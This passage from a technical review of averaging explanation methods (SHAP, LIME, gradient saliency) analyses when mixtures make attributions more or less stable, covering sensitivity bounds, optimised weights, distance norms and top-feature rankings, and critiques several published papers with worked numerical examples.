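| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
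| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.3375 |
| 1 (A alone) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The mixture is most stable when the weight on A is 0.25, because the two methods' changes at the near neighbour then cancel exactly. Any weight on A between 0 and two thirds gives a mixture more stable than either method alone. Above two thirds, the mixture is less stable than method B.

Method A alone gives the lowest max sensitivity. For every mixture, the explanation changes most at the far neighbour, and that change shrinks steadily as A gets more weight. A bank that picks a weight of 0.25 to minimise average sensitivity has a max sensitivity of 0.475, compared with 0.40 for A alone.

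### Comparisons with the best single method

Bhatt and colleagues' inequality guarantees only that a convex combination of explanation functions is no more sensitive than its most sensitive component. It doesn't support their conclusion that the combination is "at most as sensitive as any of the explanation functions taken alone". Suppose an input has one neighbour, and moving to it changes one method's explanation by (0.1, 0) and another's by (0.5, 0). An equal mix of the two changes by (0.3, 0), three times as much as the more stable method.

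An average of real methods can also be more sensitive than the best single method. On VGG16, an image classifier, Decker and colleagues found that the plain average of seven gradient-based methods had an average sensitivity of 0.596, while guided backpropagation alone had 0.515. That is below the mean of the seven methods' own scores, 0.81, so the result is consistent with the inequality, which also holds for the squared distances they used. On three of the other four networks, the plain average was again more sensitive than the best single method. On the fourth, MobileNetV2, it was less sensitive than every method it combined.

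In an earlier paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) make a similar argument with more careful wording. They suppose that a true explanation exists and measure each method's error as the squared distance between its explanation and the true one. They prove that the average explanation has a smaller error than the "typical" method, whose error they define as the mean over all the methods, but they don't claim that it has a smaller error than the best method. The proof assumes that the methods don't all give identical attributions.

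Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar result about error and again overstate it when they conclude that aggregating does better than using one explanation function alone. If the true explanation is (1, 0), and one method returns (1, 0) while another returns (0, 1), their average is less accurate than the first method.

*MESD* describes a convex combination of explainers such as SHAP and LIME as a stabilizing mechanism. Combining methods reduces the risk of picking an unstable one, but someone who already knows which method is the most stable may lose stability by adding the others.

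In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) make the opposite claim, that an aggregate is never more robust than its most robust part. Methods A and B are a counterexample for average sensitivity, since their equal mix scores 0.275 and the better method alone scores 0.30. Vascotto and colleagues instead measure robustness by rank correlation and support their claim with experiments.

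Their claim can fail under rank correlation too. Suppose two methods both return (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at the original input. At a neighbour, one returns (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the other (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Each method swaps the ranks of two features, so its rank correlation between the two inputs is 0.5. The average of the two methods is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at both inputs, so its rank correlation is 1.

The experiments suggest that such cancellation may be uncommon in practice. In a follow-up, *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. On all five datasets, the averaged explanation's robustness score was below the mean of the three models' scores (74.6% against 78.3% on Adult, for example). This could not happen under the conditions of the inequality, but those conditions didn't hold.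 Rank correlation isn't a norm, and they scored the average only on neighbours where all three models kept their predictions, while each single model had its own set of neighbours.

### Where the best weights lie

Bhatt and colleagues also conclude, without adequate support, that the best weights for two methods are always 0 and 1, which would leave no reason to mix them for stability. They cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but the expression they reach is still the sensitivity of the mixture, and nothing in it requires the minimum to occur at a weight of 0 or 1.

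Their conclusion would follow if the mixture's sensitivity equaled the upper bound from the inequality, which is a straight line in $w$. But the sensitivity is a convex function of $w$, so its curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Its maximum on an interval is always at an end, but its minimum can be anywhere. For methods A and B, the minimum is at $w = 0.25$. For the methods that move by (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0), the curve is a straight line, and using only the more stable method gives the lowest sensitivity.

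Their last conclusion is correct, but it follows without their argument. If a bank searches over all values of $w$, including 0 and 1, the best mixture is at least as stable as the better single method, because the search includes using that method alone.

This guarantee covers the average over the data used in the search, so an individual applicant's average sensitivity can still rise. Suppose the difference vectors in the running example belong to one applicant, and a second applicant has a single neighbour, for which method A's explanation changes by (0.2, 0) and method B's by (0.1, 0). The best shared weight on A is still 0.25, which lowers the average sensitivity over the two applicants from 0.20 with method B alone to about 0.18. But the second applicant's own average sensitivity rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

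### Weights that change with the input

Choosing separate weights for each applicant might seem to solve this problem, but it breaks the first step of the proof. If the weight on $g_1$ is $w(x)$ at the original input and $w(z)$ at the neighbour, the aggregate's difference vector becomes

$$w(x)\,\Delta_1(z) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\Delta_2(z) + \big(w(z) - w(x)\big)\big(g_1(z) - g_2(z)\big).$$

The extra term is the change in weight times the disagreement between the two methods. It vanishes if the weights stay fixed or the methods agree. Otherwise the limit on average sensitivity becomes

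$$w(x)\,\mu(g_1) + \big(1 - w(x)\big)\mu(g_2) + \mathbb{E}_z\Big[ |w(z) - w(x)|\; \|g_1(z) - g_2(z)\| \Big].$$

The extra term can account for all of the sensitivity. For example, if one explanation function returns (1, 0) for every loan applicant and another always returns (0, 1), both have an average sensitivity of zero, and so does any mixture of them with fixed weights. But if all the weight goes to (1, 0) when income is the lower number and to (0, 1) when credit history is, the result is gradient saliency for the loan model, which differs by 1.41 between Ana and Ben.

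Even small changes in weight can matter. With a fixed weight of 0.25 on method A, the mixture is 0.0625 more stable than method B alone. If the two methods' attributions are a distance of 1 apart at each neighbour, an average weight change of more than 0.0625 could cancel that advantage.

A weaker guarantee holds if the weights vary smoothly. If the weight function has a Lipschitz constant of $L_w$ and the methods' explanations never differ by more than $C$, the extra term is at most $L_w C$ times the average distance to a neighbour. A rule that switches to whichever method looks most stable at each input has no such bound.

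Several published averaging methods adapt their weights to the input. Decker and colleagues choose weights separately for each image, and the weights of many attribution methods cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across images. Their optimisation holds an image's weights fixed while comparing it with noisy copies. But a noisy copy submitted as a new image gets new weights, so the optimised score can understate how much the explanation changes.

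Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness*, mix LIME and SHAP to explain how a model finds medical terms in Chinese clinical texts. They score each method on the stability of its explanations and on how strongly those explanations emphasise the first and last tokens of a term. For each score, they divide LIME's result by the sum of LIME's and SHAP's, and the weight on LIME is the mean of the two fractions. The average scores they report give a weight of about 0.48. If they use that value for every text, the mixture has fixed weights and the inequality applies. If they recalculate it for each text, as their calling the method adaptive suggests, the extra term applies again.

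Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA) explains an input by averaging the SHAP attributions of the nearest training points, with more weight on closer points. Bhatt and colleagues, who proposed it, infer that AVA must be less sensitive than SHAP because it is a convex combination of SHAP attributions. But the training points' attributions are constants, so AVA's explanations differ between inputs only because the weights and the choice of training points change. The inequality they rely on omits the term for these changes, so it can't settle whether AVA is less sensitive than SHAP. Their experiments did find AVA less sensitive, which is better evidence than the proof.

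Rescaling can also change the weights unintentionally. If methods are rescaled before they are combined, as in Bhatt and colleagues' work, the inequality applies to the rescaled methods, whose sensitivities may differ from the originals'. Rescaling the average itself to length 1 is riskier. Suppose one method returns (1, 0) at both inputs while another goes from (−0.96, 0.28) to (−0.96, −0.28). These attributions all have length 1, and the methods' sensitivities are 0 and 0.56. Their equal-weight average goes from (0.02, 0.14) to (0.02, −0.14), a change of 0.28, which equals the limit set by the inequality. Rescaling both averages to length 1 increases the change to 1.98, more than three times that of the less stable method.

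Losing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make a mixture less stable, because the extra term can cancel part of the movement. Rieger and Hansen propose a variant of the plain average that divides each feature's mean score by the standard deviation of the methods' scores for that feature plus a small constant. This gives less weight to features on which the methods disagree, and the weights change with the input. In tests by Decker and colleagues, this variant was slightly more stable than the plain average on all five networks (0.582 versus 0.596 on VGG16, for example).

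## How much averaging different methods helps

The inequality sets an upper limit on a mixture's average sensitivity, but the actual value is often lower. Under squared l2 distance, the actual value is easy to calculate because it depends only on how far each method's attribution moves and how much each pair of attributions moves in the same direction.

### Squared sensitivity as a quadratic form

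Let $\Delta_i(z)$ be the difference vector of method $i$ at a neighbour $z$. With fixed weights, the mixture's difference vector is $\Delta_w = \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$. Its squared length is its inner product with itself, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_w\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j M_{ij} = w^\top M w, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j].$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix $M$ is one method's squared sensitivity. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two methods' attributions tend to change in the same direction, and negative if their changes tend to cancel.

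Method A has difference vectors of (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4) at its two neighbours, and method B has (−0.1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The entries are:

- $M_{AA}$ = (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125
- $M_{BB}$ = (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13
- $M_{AB}$ = (−0.03 + 0.20)/2 = 0.085

An equal mix of A and B therefore has a squared sensitivity of 0.25 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.085, or about 0.106, which is lower than either method's. Taking square roots to return to the original units gives 0.326 for the mix, 0.354 for A and 0.361 for B.

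For seven methods, $M$ has 28 distinct entries. An evaluator has to estimate them only once, and can then calculate the squared sensitivity of any mixture without running an explanation function again.

### The diversity term

The earlier formula for the gain from mixing takes only a few steps to derive. At any neighbour, each method's difference vector equals $\Delta_w$ plus a deviation from it. Squaring the lengths and taking the weighted average gives

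$$\sum_i w_i \|\Delta_i\|^2 = \|\Delta_w\|^2 + \sum_i w_i \|\Delta_i - \Delta_w\|^2 + 2\,\Delta_w \cdot \sum_i w_i (\Delta_i - \Delta_w).$$

The last term is zero, because weighted deviations from a weighted average cancel. The middle term can also be written as a sum over pairs of methods. After averaging over the neighbours, this becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_w\|^2 = \sum_i w_i M_{ii} - \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2.$$

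The first part is the weighted average of the methods' squared sensitivities, and the second is the diversity term. For the equal mix of A and B, the weighted average is 0.1275. The two methods' difference vectors are 0.4 apart at the near neighbour and 0.1 apart at the far one, so the diversity term is 0.25 × (0.16 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.021. Subtracting the diversity term from the weighted average gives 0.106 again.

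### The best weights for two methods

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on A:

$$w^* = \frac{M_{BB} - M_{AB}}{M_{AA} + M_{BB} - 2M_{AB}} = \frac{0.045}{0.085} \approx 0.53.$$

Some mixture of two methods is more stable than both if and only if $M_{AB}$ is smaller than both $M_{AA}$ and $M_{BB}$. Otherwise the more stable method alone is best. Equivalently, mixing helps when the correlation between the methods' movements, $\rho = M_{AB}/\sqrt{M_{AA}M_{BB}}$, is lower than the ratio of the smaller typical movement to the larger one, where the typical movement is the square root of the squared sensitivity. For A and B, the correlation is 0.67 and the ratio is 0.98, so mixing helps. If one method typically moved twice as far as the other, mixing would help only if the correlation were below 0.5.

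Even if two methods' movements are uncorrelated, their equal-weight average is more stable than the more stable one alone only if the other's squared sensitivity is less than three times as large. A plain average is therefore risky when one method is much less stable than the rest.

With more than two methods, using only the most stable one is best if its matrix entry with every other method is at least as large as its diagonal entry. Otherwise, a numerical solver can find the best weights.

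The best weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Halving all of method B's scores lowers $M_{BB}$ to 0.0325 and $M_{AB}$ to 0.0425. The best mixture then puts all the weight on B, although B's explanations carry the same information as before. The scores therefore need a common scale before anyone fits the weights, and the choice of that scale affects the result.

### Why squaring changes the best weight

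Without squaring, the best weight on A was 0.25. At that weight, the two methods' changes at the near neighbour cancel exactly. Raising the weight by 0.01 adds 0.004 to the change at the near neighbour and subtracts only 0.001 from the change at the far one. Average sensitivity counts both changes equally, so it gets worse.

Squared sensitivity penalizes large changes more heavily. At a weight of 0.25, the explanation changes by 0.475 at the far neighbour and not at all at the near one, so a small reduction at the far neighbour lowers squared sensitivity even if it comes with a slightly larger increase at the near one. This holds until the far change is four times the near change, at a weight of 0.53.

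| What the bank minimises | Best weight on A | Average sensitivity | Root of squared sensitivity | Max sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.238 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Squared sensitivity | 0.53 | 0.279 | 0.326 | 0.447 |
| Max sensitivity | 1 | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.400 |

Squared sensitivity is a compromise between average sensitivity and the largest change. If a bank uses it, average sensitivity is 18% above the minimum, but the largest change is somewhat smaller. The square root of squared sensitivity is never lower than average sensitivity, so a low squared sensitivity guarantees a low average.

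### How much more methods can add

Suppose a bank averages $m$ methods with equal weights. Each has a squared sensitivity of $s^2$, and the movements of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$. The sum $w^\top M w$ then has $m$ diagonal terms of $s^2/m^2$ and $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal terms of $\rho s^2/m^2$, which add up to

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches $\rho s^2$. If the correlation is positive, no number of methods can bring the average below that floor.

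| Correlation | 2 methods | 7 methods | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The values are fractions of a single method's squared sensitivity. Averaging two methods always achieves half of the possible reduction, and averaging seven achieves six sevenths. With a correlation of 0.8, squared sensitivity can fall by at most 20%, so its square root, the typical movement, can fall by at most 11%.

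Scores from gradient-based methods are likely to change together, because the methods all use the same gradients, which jump at the same places. If instead the changes in LIME's and SHAP's scores came only from independent sampling noise of equal size, averaging the two would halve the squared sensitivity. But doubling the number of samples for either method would do the same with about the same total compute, without mixing two definitions of importance.

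### Simple averages of heatmaps

Rieger and Hansen tested two rules for combining heatmaps. Both first rescale each heatmap so that its scores sum to one. The first rule then takes the plain mean. The second, their variance-weighted mean, divides each feature's mean score by $\sigma + \epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that feature's scores across methods and $\epsilon$ is a constant.

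In their image experiments they set $\epsilon$ to ten times the average $\sigma$, which makes the second rule almost the same as the first. Measured in units of the average $\sigma$, the second rule divides a feature's score by 10 if all methods agree on it, by 11 if their disagreement is average, and by 13 if it is three times the average. Even in the last case, the score shrinks by only 23% relative to a feature on which all methods agree. This probably explains why the two rules scored within half a point of each other on all five ImageNet networks in a test of whether the heatmaps identified relevant parts of the image.

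For that test, they divided each image into about 300 segments, replaced the segments in order of importance, and measured how quickly the model's output fell. The plain mean scored higher than all six single methods on four networks (on ResNet101, for example, it scored 81.1 against 77.8 for the best single method). On ResNet50 it tied with guided backpropagation at 80.9. In a different test on handwritten digits, a simpler task, the averages did about as well as the best single method.

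Rieger and Hansen also altered 100 images to make each one's heatmap resemble that of another image. The average combined gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The attacker knew which methods were in the average. The attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.54 for the average, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. Attacks on one method also transferred poorly to others, which suggests that the most damaging change for one method is often not the most damaging for another. Because the changes were adversarial, these results don't show how much averaging helps with ordinary noise.

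### Optimised weights

Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each image. Their approach works for any measure of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma_1 \phi - \gamma_2\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the attribution, $\gamma_1$ is a matrix that extracts some information from it, and $\gamma_2$ is the value that this information should match. For infidelity, $\gamma_1$ adds up the scores of the features that the evaluator changes, and $\gamma_2$ is the actual change in the model's output. For squared sensitivity, $\gamma_1$ leaves the attribution unchanged and $\gamma_2$ is the attribution at a noisy copy of the input.

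If $\Phi$ is a matrix with one method's attribution in each column, the problem becomes

$$\min_w\; w^\top \mathbb{E}[\Gamma^\top \Gamma]\, w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $\Gamma$ is $\gamma_1\Phi$ with the target subtracted from every column. This is a convex quadratic programme, so a standard solver finds the best weights. Two such measures also add up to a third of the same kind, so one programme can minimise sensitivity and infidelity together.

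Their Theorem 4.2 expresses a mixture's score as the weighted average of the individual methods' scores minus a diversity term. The theorem holds as printed for infidelity. Suppose removing some features lowers the output by 1.0, and two methods predict drops of 1.4 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average prediction, 1.1, has a squared error of 0.01, so the diversity term is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

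The split for sensitivity has to use difference vectors, as in the corrected formula. $\mathbb{E}[\Gamma^\top\Gamma]$ is the matrix $M$ if the target in each column is that method's own attribution at the noisy copy. The appendix's formulas for fitting the weights match this version, so the flaw in the theorem doesn't affect the fitted weights.

Theorem 4.3 concerns weights estimated from $m$ samples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimated weights $\hat{w}$ for $k$ methods satisfy

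$$Q(\phi^{\hat{w}}) - \min_w Q(\phi^w) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$, but when the measure is sensitivity, the constant $C$ grows with the square root of the number of scores. With 50 samples, seven methods, $\delta = 0.05$ and one score for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image, the bound is about 1,000 if no method's attribution changes by more than 1. This bound is useless because no squared sensitivity could then exceed 1.

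Working with $M$ gives a much better bound. The products of the weights sum to one, so the error in estimating $w^\top M w$ can't exceed the largest error in an entry of $M$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample mean, then bounds the gap by $2c\sqrt{2\ln(k(k+1)/\delta)/m}$, where $c$ is the largest squared movement of any method. In the same case, this bound is about 1.06. It doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but it is too large to guarantee anything with 50 samples, so the experiments are better evidence that 50 samples are enough.

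### Results on ImageNet

Decker and colleagues took 500 random ImageNet images and added uniform noise of up to 0.1. They fitted the weights for each image on 50 noisy copies and tested them on 200 new ones. They compared seven methods, taking the absolute values of each attribution and dividing them by its largest score. The methods were gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies instead of their mean. They left out guided backpropagation for MLP-Mixer. The table gives average sensitivities.

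| Network | Most stable single method | Plain mean | Variance-weighted mean | Weights fitted for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.476 | 0.349 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.568 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.473 |

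The fitted weights lowered average sensitivity by 15% to 32% compared with the best single method. The plain mean's mixed results fit the condition for equal weights. On VGG16, four of the seven methods scored between 0.88 and 1.00, so equal weights gave unstable methods too much influence. On MobileNetV2, the only network where the plain mean beat the best single method, the methods' scores were closer together, from 0.75 to 1.03.

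They repeated the test with ResNet18 on four other datasets, without guided backpropagation. The plain mean beat the best single method on three of them. On the fourth, a set of skin images called DermaMNIST, the plain mean scored 0.475, worse than VarGrad's 0.390. The fitted weights scored 0.389, barely better than VarGrad alone.

It is unclear whether these scores are squared or unsquared distances, though unsquared seems more likely. The appendix defines them as squared, but Decker and colleagues calculated them with Quantus, which by default divides one unsquared length by another. With 50,176 pixel scores between 0 and 1, a squared distance of 0.994 for gradient saliency on VGG16 would mean that a typical pixel score changed by only 0.004. If the distances are unsquared, the fitted weights minimised a slightly different quantity from the one in the table, and weights fitted directly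 to unsquared distances might do even better.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how correlated the methods are. On VGG16, the plain mean's score was 74% of the methods' average score. If the scores are squared distances, the average off-diagonal entry of $M$ is about 0.69 times the average diagonal entry. If they are unsquared, squaring them first gives a ratio of about 0.44. Either way, the methods' attributions tend to change together, which limits how much adding more methods of the same kind could help.

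A smaller test on 100 images with ResNet18 supports this. Average sensitivity with fitted weights fell from 0.52 with two methods to 0.43 with three, and four more methods only brought it down to 0.41. The third method was guided backpropagation, so the large drop may have come from adding an especially stable method. (Guided backpropagation has also failed a test of whether its heatmaps depend on what the network has learned.)

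Mixing different types of method helped a little. Three gradient-based methods scored 0.65, and three methods that alter the input (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation) scored 0.49. All six together scored 0.46. The second group scored patches of the image instead of single pixels, which may partly explain why it was more stable.

### Results for infidelity

The same procedure can fit the weights to infidelity instead. For this test, Decker and colleagues used a different set of seven methods, including Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps. They blurred a random 20% of each image and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change.

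| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Weights fitted for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin-T | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The fitted weights lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method. The plain mean was worse than the best single method on all five networks and all four extra datasets, although several of these gaps were tiny.

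Fitting the weights to only one measure can make the other worse. On MobileNetV2, weights fitted only to infidelity gave an average sensitivity of 0.792, compared with 0.586 for the plain mean. Weights fitted to both measures gave 0.536, and also gave lower infidelity than any single method on all five networks in the table.

The procedure can also choose between settings of one method. When Decker and colleagues used it to combine six versions of LIME, it gave more weight to the versions with fewer non-zero scores when the object in the image was small than when it was large. This seems sensible, since fewer parts of the image should matter when the object is small.

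### Fixed or refitted weights

All of these sensitivity scores depend on whether the weights are refitted when the image changes. Decker and colleagues hold each image's weights fixed while fitting, but they don't state whether they also did so in the test on 200 new copies. Quantus reruns the explanation function on every copy, so the weights were refitted each time only if that function included the whole fitting procedure rather than a fixed mixture.

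The weights were probably kept fixed, given how long refitting them would have taken. Fitting weights for stability took 22.6 seconds per image on VGG16, because all seven methods have to explain 50 noisy copies of the image. Refitting them for 200 copies of each of 500 images would have taken about 26 days for VGG16 alone on the graphics card used for timing.

If so, the score of 0.424 leaves out the extra change a user would see when the weights are refitted to a slightly different photograph. The plain mean involves no refitting, so the comparison may favour the fitted weights.

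The extra change could be significant even if the two photographs are almost identical, because the fitted weights depend on random samples. For methods A and B, any weight between about 0.42 and 0.64 gives a squared sensitivity within 1% of the minimum, so sampling error could move the weight by 0.1 with almost no effect on the fitted score. But if A's and B's attributions are a distance of 1 apart, that shift moves the explanation by 0.1, nearly a third of the mixture's typical movement.

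One solution is to fit a single set of weights for all inputs by averaging their matrices before solving for the weights. In the earlier example, the second applicant's only neighbour changes A's attribution by (0.2, 0) and B's by (0.1, 0). Fitting the applicants separately would give A a weight of 0.53 for the first and 0 for the second, while the averaged matrix gives 0.37 for both. The shared weight lowers the average squared sensitivity from 0.070 with B alone to 0.064, and the inequality applies because the weight never changes. Separate weights would give 0.058, but only if each applicant's weights stayed fixed. Decker and colleagues don't report results for optimised weights shared across images, so it's unclear how much of their improvement would remain.

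### Recent combinations

Most recent work uses simpler rules. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) measures whether different demographic groups get equally stable explanations. It averages SHAP and LIME with equal weights, and cites Bhatt and colleagues as showing that an average "can yield a more stable explanation than either component". This happens only if the two methods' explanations change differently enough between similar inputs. *GESD* measures these changes with the l1 norm, under which averaging helps in fewer cases than under the l2 norm. *MESD*, a related paper by the same authors, first rescales each attribution by its l1 norm, and lets the user choose the weights or optimise them to reflect each explainer's reliability.

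Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, average SHAP and LIME attributions for a model that predicts loan defaults, and check whether the two methods agree enough for the average to be meaningful. The methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the model had only 17 features, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about six. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43 and not statistically significant. This is a reasonable check on whether the methods describe the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the average is more stable, because two methods can rank features differently while their attributions change in similar ways when the input changes.

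They also rescale each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. Doing this to signed scores would turn (−0.4, 0, 0.6) into (0, 0.4, 1), so a feature that contributed nothing would appear to matter more than one that strongly lowered the risk.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which looks for simple rules that keep the prediction the same. They score each explanation on complexity, faithfulness and stability, and turn the three scores into a weight. They then replace each feature's importance with one over the square of its rank, so the top feature counts for 1 and the second for a quarter. Finally, they rank the features by the weighted sum of these values.

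Chatterjee and colleagues mainly aim for a combined ranking that avoids the worst score on any measure. Any mixture with fixed weights always does this for sensitivity under a norm. But they calculate new weights for every input and convert the result back into a ranking, so whether their method meets the goal has to be tested. The steep scale also makes the top of the ranking fragile, since swapping the first two features in one method changes each of their values by 0.75.

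Another approach is to leave out unstable methods. Vascotto and colleagues excluded LIME and SHAP from their averages because both had low robustness scores. On the Adult dataset, the rank correlation between explanations of similar inputs was 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, compared with 0.85 for DeepLIFT. Excluding unstable methods is sensible with equal weights, which can't reduce the influence of a bad method. They also point out that scores can cancel out in a plain mean. If three models give a feature scores of 1, 1 and −2, the mean is zero, even though the feature is important in all three.

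*ABE* (2025) describes a toolkit that selects the most robust and faithful explanation instead of averaging. If the methods' movements are highly correlated and one method is clearly the most stable, the quadratic programme would also give that method all the weight. But if the toolkit switches methods from one input to the next, the switch itself adds to the change in the explanation, just as refitting the weights does.

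## Which distance measures keep the guarantee

The limit on a mixture's average sensitivity holds when the distance between two explanations is any norm of their difference, because the proof uses only the triangle inequality and the scaling property of norms. It can fail for distances that rescale or rank the attributions first, such as cosine distance or the overlap between lists of top features.

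### Functions of a norm

An evaluator may apply a function $\varphi$ to each movement before averaging over neighbours, for example by squaring it. The limit still holds if $\varphi$ is increasing and convex (meaning that it never flattens out as the movement grows):

$$\varphi(\|\Delta_w\|) \le \varphi\big(w\|\Delta_1\| + (1-w)\|\Delta_2\|\big) \le w\,\varphi(\|\Delta_1\|) + (1-w)\,\varphi(\|\Delta_2\|).$$

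The left inequality needs $\varphi$ to be increasing, and the right one needs it to be convex. Squaring a length meets both conditions.

Scoring functions that flatten out as distance grows can make a mixture look less stable than every method in it. Suppose one method's explanation moves by 1 at one neighbour and not at all at another, and a second method's does the reverse. Their equal mix moves by 0.5 at both neighbours, so all three have an average sensitivity of 0.5. But under *MESD*'s scoring, which averages 1/(1 + distance), each method gets 0.75 and the mix only 0.67. Counting movements above a threshold has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.4, each method has one large movement and the mix has two.

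Bhatt and colleagues allow any distance metric in their definition of average sensitivity, but they prove the inequality only for the l2 distance. A metric has to obey the triangle inequality, and that isn't enough here. The angle between two attributions obeys it, for example, but averaging can still increase the angle. What the proof needs is

$$D\big(wa + (1-w)b,\; wa' + (1-w)b'\big) \le w\,D(a, a') + (1-w)\,D(b, b'),$$

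where $a$ and $a'$ are one method's attributions at the two inputs, and $b$ and $b'$ are the other's.

### What the three norms reward

Averaging often replaces one large change with several small ones, and the measured size of the combined change depends on the norm. Suppose seven methods each change the score of a different feature by 1. Their plain average changes seven scores by one seventh each.

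| Norm | Movement of each method | Movement of the average |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | 1 | 0.38 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 0.14 |

The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes in the features' attributions, so a given total change counts the same whether it falls on one feature or is spread over several. This suits attributions that add up to the model's output, such as SHAP's with a baseline of zero. If the output stays the same, half the l1 distance is the amount of attribution that moves between features. For integrated gradients, Ana's and Ben's explanations are 8 apart because 4.0 points of attribution move from income to credit history.

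Spreading the same total change over more features reduces the l-infinity norm the most, so this norm is suitable if only a large change in a single score would mislead anyone. The sum of the $k$ largest changes is also a norm, and it lies between the l-infinity and l1 norms. An auditor who cares about one sensitive feature, such as age, can measure the change in that score alone, and the limit still holds.

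*Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) argues that these norms treat all features as equally important, so a small distance can hide a change in the top features. An evaluator can weight some features more heavily and keep the guarantee, as long as the weights are the same for every input. The guarantee may not hold if the evaluator measures only the features that currently rank highest, because that set can change along with the explanation.

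### Top features

Two methods can each keep the same top feature while their average switches from one to the other.

| | Original input | Neighbour | l2 movement | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant method | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | Income at both |
| Second method | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1.1) | 0.2 | Credit history at both |
| Equal mix | (0.5, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.55) | 0.1 | Income, then credit history |

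The mix stays within the limit under the l2 norm, but the reason a loan applicant would see first has changed. Rank correlation is 1 (the best possible value) for each method and −1 (the worst) for the mix.

The problem arises because the methods disagree. One method scores income far above credit history and the other does the reverse, so their average leaves the two features almost tied. If the scores are non-negative and all methods have the same top feature at an input, their average has that top feature too.

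*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) measures this kind of safety margin as the expected gap, over a neighbourhood, between the scores of a top-$k$ feature and one outside the top $k$. For a fixed pair of features, a mixture's expected gap is the weighted average of the methods' expected gaps. In the example, income leads by 1 in the constant method and trails by an average of 1 in the other, so the mixture's expected gap is zero.

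For a single neighbour, the top $k$ features can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th highest scores. The mix didn't meet this condition, because its gap at the original input was 0.05 and one score moved by 0.1.

Near-ties seem to be common in practice. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested whether repeated sampling could establish the order of features in Shapley explanations. At a 5% error threshold, sampling could not verify even the top feature on more than a quarter of inputs.

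Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that norms can miss changes in the top-ranked features. They ran SHAP five times on the same inputs, using a different sample of 100 background rows each time. With a neural network trained on a credit dataset, about 0% of the pairs of runs exceeded their threshold for a large l2 distance, but 49% exceeded their threshold for different top-three sets. They set the l2 threshold by randomly dividing a fixed total of 0.4 among the features, so it may have been too lenient for inputs with small scores. However, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, a figure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

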